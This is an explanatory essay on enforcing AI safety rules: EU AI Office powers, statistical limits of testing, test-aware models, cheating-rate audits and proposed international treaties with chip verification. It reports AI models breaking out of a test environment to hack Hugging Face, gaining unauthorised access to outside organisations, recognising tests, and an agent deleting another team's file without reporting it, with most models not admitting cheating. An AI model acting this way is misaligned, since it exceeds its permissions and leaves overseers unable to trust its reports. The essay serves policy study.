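The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

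The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. On September 1 the Commission said that more than 30 companies had received them, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that more than 30 companies had to describe how they comply with copyright rules. She said only some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they guard their models against theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release.

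Some of the copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. Regulators can spot that violation by checking the company's website. A summary that says little is harder to judge, and Euractiv reports that many developers had published only cursory information.

Larger developers had also been hesitant to share information before the powers took effect, an AI Office official complained in March (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). They are legally obliged, however, to answer a formal request. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can issue a second, and the company can then be fined for failing to respond.

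The evaluation unit has only 36 people, about one for each company that received a request (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office has sought outside help through a tender that includes safety testing of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own.

The AI Office faced its first hard case after two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

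In October the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

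It is disputed whether the companies broke the law. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. They expected formal investigations to open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. If the exemption covers such tests, the act's safety duties would not apply to some of the work done when a new model is least understood.

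The EU can impose much larger fines than California. Suppose a developer could earn an extra 20 million dollars or euros by releasing a model a few weeks early without finishing its safety tests. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single violation would be profitable even if the state were certain to find it. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. A fine of that size would deter the early release if the chance of being fined exceeded about 2 per cent. But the Commission would first have to prove that the testing was inadequate, and the law does not specify how much testing is enough.

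### An outside check on a developer's report

In the autumn of 2026, civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders to complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. In the letter, which Uuk summarises, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and the use of computing power.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has already tried to verify such claims from outside, by reviewing part of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The report covered the possibility that AI would speed up AI research so much that safety work could not keep pace. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe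 its speed had doubled.

METR read a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and a large amount of internal data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

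It was defensible to describe an estimate of 1.97 as "less than two", but the description left out how close the company had come to the threshold, which mattered most to outsiders. Disputes over the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests had a similar cause, since an estimate near a threshold can fall on either side of it. In this case, the party that made the estimate also chose how to describe it.

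The episode is good evidence that outside reviewers with access can find things that readers of a published report cannot, but weaker evidence that the public can check the reviewers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed, but not what was in them. Anthropic had also given METR access voluntarily, whereas the AI Office can demand documents without a company's consent and can read trade secrets without publishing them.

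Anthropic may also have disclosed more than it had to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he was at first sceptical of these reports but came to value them because Anthropic had revealed alarming information it could have withheld. Regulators who depend on voluntary disclosure have to be careful about punishing it. The Commission learned of the summer's hacking incidents at least partly because the developers disclosed them, and a company that expects a large fine for an incident it reports has a reason to define "incident" narrowly.

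### Why the weights do not show whether a model is safe

A tanker inspector can see a segregated ballast tank and know what it does, but an inspector who opens a frontier model's file finds no component labelled as a safeguard. The file contains the model's weights, hundreds of billions of numbers or more that determine how the model behaves. Training adjusts them all together until the model predicts text and completes tasks well, and no engineer decides what any one of them is for.

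Regulators can still use the file to identify a model. Software can reduce the file to a short digital fingerprint, and if the fingerprint of the model on a company's servers matches that of the model an evaluator tested, the two are the same. Regulators can therefore confirm which version was tested, a problem they also face with cars that update wirelessly, but the fingerprint doesn't show how that version will behave.

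Interpretability researchers study the patterns of activity inside a model to learn how it works. They have linked some patterns to specific topics and behaviours, but they cannot yet understand a model well enough to certify that it lacks a dangerous tendency. So regulators and developers rely mainly on behavioural tests, in which they give the model tasks and watch what it does.

Behavioural tests can cover only a tiny share of what people might ask a model. If a model recognises 100,000 different tokens, there are 100,000^10, or 10^50, possible inputs of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

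### What a clean test result proves

A failed test can be conclusive. If a model gives a tester working instructions for something dangerous, it is able to do so, however often it later refuses. Passing a test is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the number of trials.

Suppose a model fails at a rate p, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

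(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

As with self-destructing landmines, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. That rate may be far too high for a model. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, and a model that handles a billion requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day at that rate.

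The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Testers usually write a limited set of scenarios and run each several times, because a model's answers vary. Suppose they run 25 scenarios five times each and see no failures. To estimate how many kinds of situation would make the model fail, they should use an n closer to 25, which gives a limit of about 11 per cent. Using n = 125 would lower the limit to 2.4 per cent, but repeated runs of one scenario provide little evidence about how the model would behave in a different situation. Even the 11 per cent limit holds only if the 25 scenarios are a random sample of everything that users do, and in practice researchers invent them.

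Failing a difficult task also doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. Developers find ways to get better results from a model for months after its release, so a finding that it cannot do something may stop being true.

A fixed standard test, like those for car brakes, would improve some of this because every developer would face the same conditions. Carmakers know the braking test in advance, but this does little harm because a car that can stop before a dummy on a track can usually stop on the road as well. If an AI test becomes public, however, its questions and answers can end up in the training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an American security company, keeps its test items private for that reason. A legal standard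 would probably have to do the same, and developers who failed would then want to know which items they had failed.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests. AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often look artificial and their training data include many descriptions of how researchers test AI.

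The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. That month, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had tested an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment. The model's output contained so many remarks about being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its real tendencies without considerable further work.

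A model that recognizes it is being tested would not necessarily behave worse elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers checked for this in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing internal patterns that seemed to represent the idea of being in a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of their scenarios, which suggests that its ordinary scores made it look a little safer than it was.

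The effect on the statistics can be large. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose that it always behaves well in those. If it fails at a rate q when it does not recognise a test, the testers observe a failure rate of only (1 − r) × q. After n clean trials, the upper limit on q is

q ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

If the model completes 3,000 clean trials and recognises none of them as tests, the upper limit on q is 0.1 per cent. If it recognises nine in ten, the limit rises to 1 per cent. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean trials can put a limit on q. Nobody knows the exact value of r, the share of tests the model recognises, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

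Regulators dealt with Volkswagen's software by measuring cars on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor how a model behaves with real users, one of the topics the AI Office has asked about. Developers can do this, within privacy limits, for models that run on their own servers. But monitoring finds failures only after they happen. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

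### How often models cheat

Cheating is easier to measure than most dangerous behaviour because it is common. A model cheats when it gets a good score, or appears to finish a task, without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking because models learn it in training that rewards them for results.

Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. It placed each model in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

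| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One Google model cheated almost eight times as often as the other, so a developer's reputation is a poor substitute for testing each model. Even the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, would matter at scale, because an agent would cheat 80 times in 10,000 tasks. However, these scenarios are designed to tempt the model, and the rate in ordinary work may be quite different.

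Low-stakes cheating may also be a sign of more serious misbehavior. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August that found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

The measured rate of cheating depends heavily on who audits the results and how. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and audited 1,518 records of their work. With ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of the successful results involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Among earlier audits of a well-known cybersecurity test, one found cheating in 3.4 per cent of successful attempts, and another, by the American standards agency NIST, found it in 0.3 per cent of all records. Different models and counting methods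 may explain some of the gap, but a tenfold difference suggests that some audits miss a lot of cheating.

Cheating also inflated the models' scores. They passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. A developer that accurately reported the first figure to a regulator would mislead it about the model's ability, perhaps without knowing it. Explicit warnings reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent.

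Asking the model does not solve the problem either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

### Open-weight models

Everything so far assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and users can then copy and alter them, as they can with public encryption software. Testing the official version does not show how altered copies behave.

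Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight models trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on general benchmarks. If the gap were the same for a particular dangerous ability, regulators who required strong safeguards on closed models would have about three months before open-weight models offered that ability without enforceable safeguards.

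The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a safeguard that is harder to remove than most. Most safeguards teach a model to refuse requests that it could fulfil. Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would learn less about them. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

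The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent. Without the filtering, the new one would have scored 57.5 points higher, and the filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Much of the skill needed for hacking is probably ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Others can also train a released model further on whatever material they have.

A rule requiring such filtering would be hard to enforce. An inspector cannot tell from the weights what the developer left out of the training data, and a score of 81 per cent looks like a failure to filter unless the inspector knows that the unfiltered model scored 90.5. That comparison comes from Moonshot, which is in China, and to check it a regulator would need the company's training data or the unfiltered model.

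The EU's duties cover the original developer of an advanced open-weight model if it offers the model in Europe, but they seldom cover people who modify the model. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and most modifications use far less. The Commission's power to recall a model is also much weaker for open-weight models. A recall would stop only the official downloads, whereas OpenAI could switch off a closed model for everyone at once.

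### Access, audits and whistleblowers

The Commission denies that its rules are only paperwork. After the summer's incidents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

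The AI Office calls technical discussions its "first tool of choice" and uses its formal powers when those discussions are not enough. A similar approach works for NHTSA partly because carmakers know that the agency can order a recall and has done the tests to justify it. The AI Office also has legal powers but has yet to show that it can do such tests. It now has the support of a panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise on testing.

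Regulators with access to the model can repeat the developer's tests, but they can also write new ones that the developer has not seen and compare the results with what the developer declared. If a company reports a cheating rate of 1 per cent and the regulator finds 30 per cent, the company should explain the difference, even though neither figure is the true rate in ordinary use. This kind of testing is better at catching false or careless declarations than dangers that both the developer and the regulator have missed.

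Employees may be the best source of information about the rest, since hundreds of people at a frontier developer know which tests it ran. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden from satellites and diplomats until a scientist defected. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. California's law protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

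Process duties make such reports more useful. If the company has a written plan, an employee who thinks a model is unsafe only has to show that the company skipped a test it had promised to run before release, rather than persuade regulators of a scientific judgement on which experts disagree. An email or a date in a log may be enough to prove that. But the plan has to promise something specific, and under all of these laws the developer writes the plan.

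## Proposed international limits on AI: a halt against supervised development

The safety laws of the EU and the American states apply only to developers that do business there, and a government that fears falling behind a rival has a reason to be lenient with its own companies. Some researchers therefore want an international agreement that either halts the development of more powerful AI or lets it continue under supervision. No such agreement exists, so the debate over which approach would be easier to enforce relies on draft texts, engineering studies and comparisons with other technologies.

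The online essay *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* argues for a halt. It claims that a halt is an easier way than regulation to reduce AI's risks to an acceptable level, leaving aside the political difficulty of getting governments to agree. The proposed halt is unusually thorough, because governments would dismantle the industry that makes AI chips.

### The case for stopping

The essay describes a treaty between the United States and China, each of which must be confident that the other is not secretly building more powerful AI. If the treaty lets some development continue, factories will keep making chips that inspectors have to track. Large data centres are easy to spot, but a country could divert a few chips at a time or build a secret factory. If an American shipment disappeared, China would have to decide whether to believe it was really lost. The essayist fears that such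 a dispute could quickly escalate to war.

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they must still find out what each one is doing. The two governments could forbid further training and let everyone run existing models, but people can make a model more useful without training it, by giving it better tools and instructions, and they can use it for AI research. If the treaty banned requests for help with AI research, users might split a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless.

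If the treaty allows new models, the governments also have to agree on which ones are safe. Even a single regulator struggles to determine this by testing, and rival governments would also have an incentive to propose tests that favour their own models. They could require every model to pass both sides' tests, but the essayist suspects that fooling the other side's tests may be easier than writing tests that nobody can fool.

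The last premise concerns breakout time. A country with working data centres can renounce the treaty and start forbidden work at once. Training a more powerful model might take months, and adapting an existing one for a forbidden purpose might take days. If the chips and factories no longer existed, the country would have to rebuild them first, which would probably give other governments years to negotiate.

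### Replies to the essay

One reader replied that supervision could be the better policy even if it were harder to enforce, provided the benefits of continued development outweighed the extra risk of cheating. The essay omits this view from its list of three coherent positions: that no international rule can slow AI much, that both a halt and more flexible rules would work, and that only a halt would work. The reader's objection is sound, since an enforceable rule is not always the best one.

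The same reader questioned the line between politics and enforcement. The essay excludes a government's reluctance to sign a treaty but counts its temptation to break one, although both come from the same incentives. The essayist answered that one should imagine being able to choose the policy but not how people behave afterwards. That is a workable definition of an enforcement problem, but it favors the halt because it assumes that countries have already agreed to give up their chip factories, and persuading them to do so would be the hardest step.

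Another reader defended mandatory safety standards, arguing that supervised development would keep most of the work in commercial companies whose results others can see, while a halt might leave it to rogue groups and secret projects. Under this reader's proposal, each developer would have to do more than pass a few tests. It would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that its system is safe enough, for independent review. Developers now devote little to such work, and the evidence might be much stronger if they devoted half their resources to it. But a reviewer in Beijing would still have to trust evidence from an American company, or vice versa.

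### A draft treaty that keeps the chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a complete draft treaty for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. People could go on using existing models, so the chips would stay in place.

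| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden |
| Smaller training runs above 10^22 operations | Allowed with approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Training runs below 10^22 operations | Allowed without oversight |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

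These limits are low. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took about 38 times as many operations as the ban would allow. The EU's extra duties for advanced models start at ten times the draft's ban threshold.

Countries would have 120 days to move their chip clusters into declared facilities, and would then update a register of them at least every 90 days. Before a run of more than 10^22 operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would examine the code and data, and both would have to approve the run in writing. If inspectors could not establish what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The American acid rain rule likewise puts the burden on the owner when a meter fails.

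The proposed halt includes a lot of supervision. *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* counts a ban on further training as a form of stopping, but says this probably doesn't go far enough while the AI chips remain.

Undeclared clusters are harder to police. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Members could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which no single country can do under the chemical weapons treaty.

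Each of the two powers would also gather its own intelligence, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The draft permits sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres if a country persists.

### Turning a cap into chips and days

An inspector cannot see a number of operations, but can count chips and measure how long they run. The two are related by

C ≈ n × s × u × t

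where C is the number of training operations, n the number of chips, s the operations each chip can perform per second, u the share of that speed that the training run achieves, and t the time in seconds. An H100 can perform just under 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At 50 per cent utilisation, 16 of them reach 10^22 operations in

t = 10^22 / (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

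The owner of a 16-chip cluster could break the monitoring rule in a week. Reaching the forbidden 10^24 operations would take a hundred times as long, or two years, which makes it impractical to break the ban. Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 chips partly for this reason.

The ban corresponds to about 11,700 chip-days, meaning one H100 running for 11,700 days or any equivalent combination.

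| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

The larger figures overstate what a cheater could achieve, because big clusters waste more of their capacity. Even so, monthly inspections of a large data centre would be useless, since the operator could exceed the cap and finish between visits. The draft therefore requires continuous on-site monitoring.

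### How better algorithms erode a cap

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If efficiency doubles, a developer who stays within the cap of 10^24 operations can build a model that used to take 2 × 10^24. To keep the same limit on capability, the treaty would have to halve the cap to 5 × 10^23. Sixteen chips would then reach the cap in one year instead of two.

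Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations when the treaty begins could soon be trained on clusters too small to monitor.

| Years after the treaty begins | Operations needed for the same model | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
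| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a roughly sevenfold gain, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This ban may be the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to keep in touch with, but concede that a small group with ordinary computers might pursue a new approach unnoticed. A better algorithm, like an encryption program, is also easy to copy once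 someone has written it down.

AI itself makes this harder. In August 2025 the team judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by being run, so the draft concentrates on training. By the autumn of 2026, according to one of Anthropic's own indicators, AI had roughly doubled the speed of the company's research. If algorithms improved twice as fast as the historical rate, the hundredfold gap between the draft's two thresholds would close in about two years instead of four. A treaty signed now would also have to control what people do with existing models. According to the draft, such controls would probably be more invasive than limits on training.

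### What dismantling the chip industry would change

*Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* avoids some of these problems by assuming that the chip supply chain is gone. Scher and colleagues agree that this would lengthen the breakout time, perhaps to a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips anyway because they think governments can track them, and because people would otherwise be unable to use today's AI.

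If all AI chips were illegal, any cluster an inspector found would be a violation, as with the missiles that the INF treaty banned. Inspectors would not have to work out what it was computing. A hidden stock would also become less useful over time, since AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years and no factory would be making replacements.

But governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. Destroying the declared chips would not prove that none remained, as Syria's chemical weapons showed. A thousand hidden H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 12 days. Hidden chips would also give their owner a larger advantage once everyone else had destroyed theirs, as Coe and Vaynman argue for nuclear weapons.

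The factories pose a similar problem, because some of the same manufacturing processes also make smartphone chips. If governments closed every such factory, people would lose far more than AI. If they left some open, inspectors would have to check that none made AI chips. That seems feasible, since AI chips currently have distinctive memory and circuits, but a halt was supposed to make such continuing supervision unnecessary. The essay's claim is strongest for a world that has already dismantled the industry. Until then, a halt needs much the same tracking of chips as supervised development does.

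### Declaring training runs instead of capping them

Daley considers a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China could train models of any size but would have to declare training runs above a threshold in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor them. An undeclared run above the threshold would be a violation even if the model was harmless. The essay's objection about tests would not apply, because the two governments would not have to agree on which models are safe. But the agreement would provide only warning, since a declared run could produce a dangerous model without violating it.

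A monitor might need to know how many chips each country has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what the training run involves. The same information could reveal which facilities do military work and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. Arms inspectors face the same secrecy problem. Daley wants monitoring systems that report only on compliance and let the inspected country check what they have reported. He says that whether this could work against a determined state is conjecture.

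Timing matters as much as detection. If the secretariat discovers a training run only after the country has trained and copied the model, the other side learns what happened but can no longer prevent it. A country that expects a lasting advantage from being first also has little reason to warn its rival, so Daley's agreement suits two governments that both doubt they can stay ahead.

### Amodei's plan

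Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes American legislation instead of a treaty in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he also supports coordination with China. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and evaluators based at the companies would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

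The plan also includes a speed limit, under which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future frontier models. This is meant to prevent a loop in which each model quickly builds a better one without people understanding the result.

An inspector can easily check whether a company has completed a risk assessment. The waiting period is harder to enforce because it bans a use that looks much like ordinary work. A model that writes software for a company's customers may also speed up the code that trains its successor. Outsiders could not tell the difference, but resident evaluators could read the records of what the model did and question the staff. The rule would also have to cover customers, since a rival could rent the new model and use it for the same research.

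| Proposal | What inspectors would check | What would show a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Dismantling the chip industry | Whether AI chips or factories for them remain | Any AI chip |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Where chips are, what they compute and what researchers study | A large undeclared cluster, or a run above the cap |
| Declaration duty described by Daley | Chip inventories and records of use | An undeclared run above the threshold |
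| Legislation proposed by Amodei | Risk assessments, test results and internal use of new models | A missing assessment, or early use of a new model for AI research |

Deciding whether to block a model would require judgement. Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports giving the government the power to block models but sees no way to avoid contested decisions, because the science of risk assessment is too weak (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, because inspectors could measure it.

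Even perfect compliance with the waiting period might not delay AI for long. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the delay would be short because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their estimate does not independently confirm Lifland's.

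Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he should stop.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", since it would give up AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland answers that making the technology safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. He would pause research now and try to negotiate a deal with China. The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning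 shot. Acting early would also make a treaty easier to enforce, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, the treaty must control every copy of it as well as further training.

Amodei's plan has found little support outside his company, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is meant to restrain. The charge has some merit, because costly tests and resident evaluators would burden a new competitor more than Anthropic. But the waiting period would restrict the leading companies most, because they have the new models. Regulators would find it just as hard to check how companies use their models, whoever gains from the plan.

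### Six ways to check how chips are used

Both a halt and supervised development would need ways to check what data centres are doing. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm both that the declared work is what the owner says it is and that no large amount of undeclared work is going on in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six layers of verification, any one of which could in principle be enough to verify compliance if it were complete.

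| Layer | What it would provide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A record of the chip's own activity | Needs research, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the cables between chips | The data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but needs vetted devices and better analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total use, to compare with declared work that inspectors partly repeat | Could fit existing chips, but needs research and secure computers that both sides trust |
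| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready, but depends on how loyal the staff are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Mostly ready, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other treaties, but hard for third countries to check |

The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but it will probably be possible to evade the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most of the other methods need years of work. One of the more promising methods is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, checks its work and resists tampering. Engineers could probably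 design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

The power meters would help a data centre show that it has too few unexplained chip-days for a violation. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s. In 30 days they provide 300,000 chip-days, and a run at the draft treaty's cap takes 11,700, or 3.9 per cent. Inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the chips' time to rule out a violation. If a cheater could spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to account for 99.7 per cent, which leaves very little room for measurement error.

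A simpler method is to restrict the cables that connect chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the owner's code. The method would suit a high cap on training compute better than a low one, because 128 H100s working alone could reach 10^24 operations in about three months. Researchers are also learning to train models over slower connections, which could let several smaller data centres share a training run.

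The work of Baker and colleagues has a similar mismatch, since they studied how to oversee thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running for 60 days provide 120,000 chip-days, about ten times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban. The halt would therefore require finer measurements than their methods are meant to provide.

Baker and colleagues point out that much of the work is the same under any rule, since inspectors must identify the models, data and code that a developer used. Inspectors can then check a cap by adding up the operations, but supervised development also requires them to test whether the model is safe and interpret the results.

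### Defining what to forbid

Some campaigners would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects that a court could not apply such a rule in time; if only the catastrophe proves that a system was forbidden, the law takes effect after the harm. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The lawyer would instead ban systems that show earlier warning signs, such as the ability to copy themselves, gather resources or deceive people systematically, and would hold developers liable regardless of intent.

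The lawyer's model is nuclear arms control, with its precise figures, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The nuclear rules are less neat than this suggests. The IAEA uses the 8-kilogram figure to set goals for its inspections, not as a legal limit on what a country may own. But the lawyer is right that inspectors need something they can measure before a disaster.

Scher and colleagues partly use the definition that the lawyer criticises. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But it presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector only has to show that a training run was too large. Because the ban also covers harmless runs, the draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

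The lawyer expects companies to find ways around limits on computing power, as Nvidia did with the American export rules. Limits on dangerous abilities would address the risk more directly. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and tests afterwards may miss an ability. An inspector can stop a training run that is about to exceed a cap on computing operations, whereas a ban on abilities may take effect only once the forbidden model exists.

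### Ending a limit

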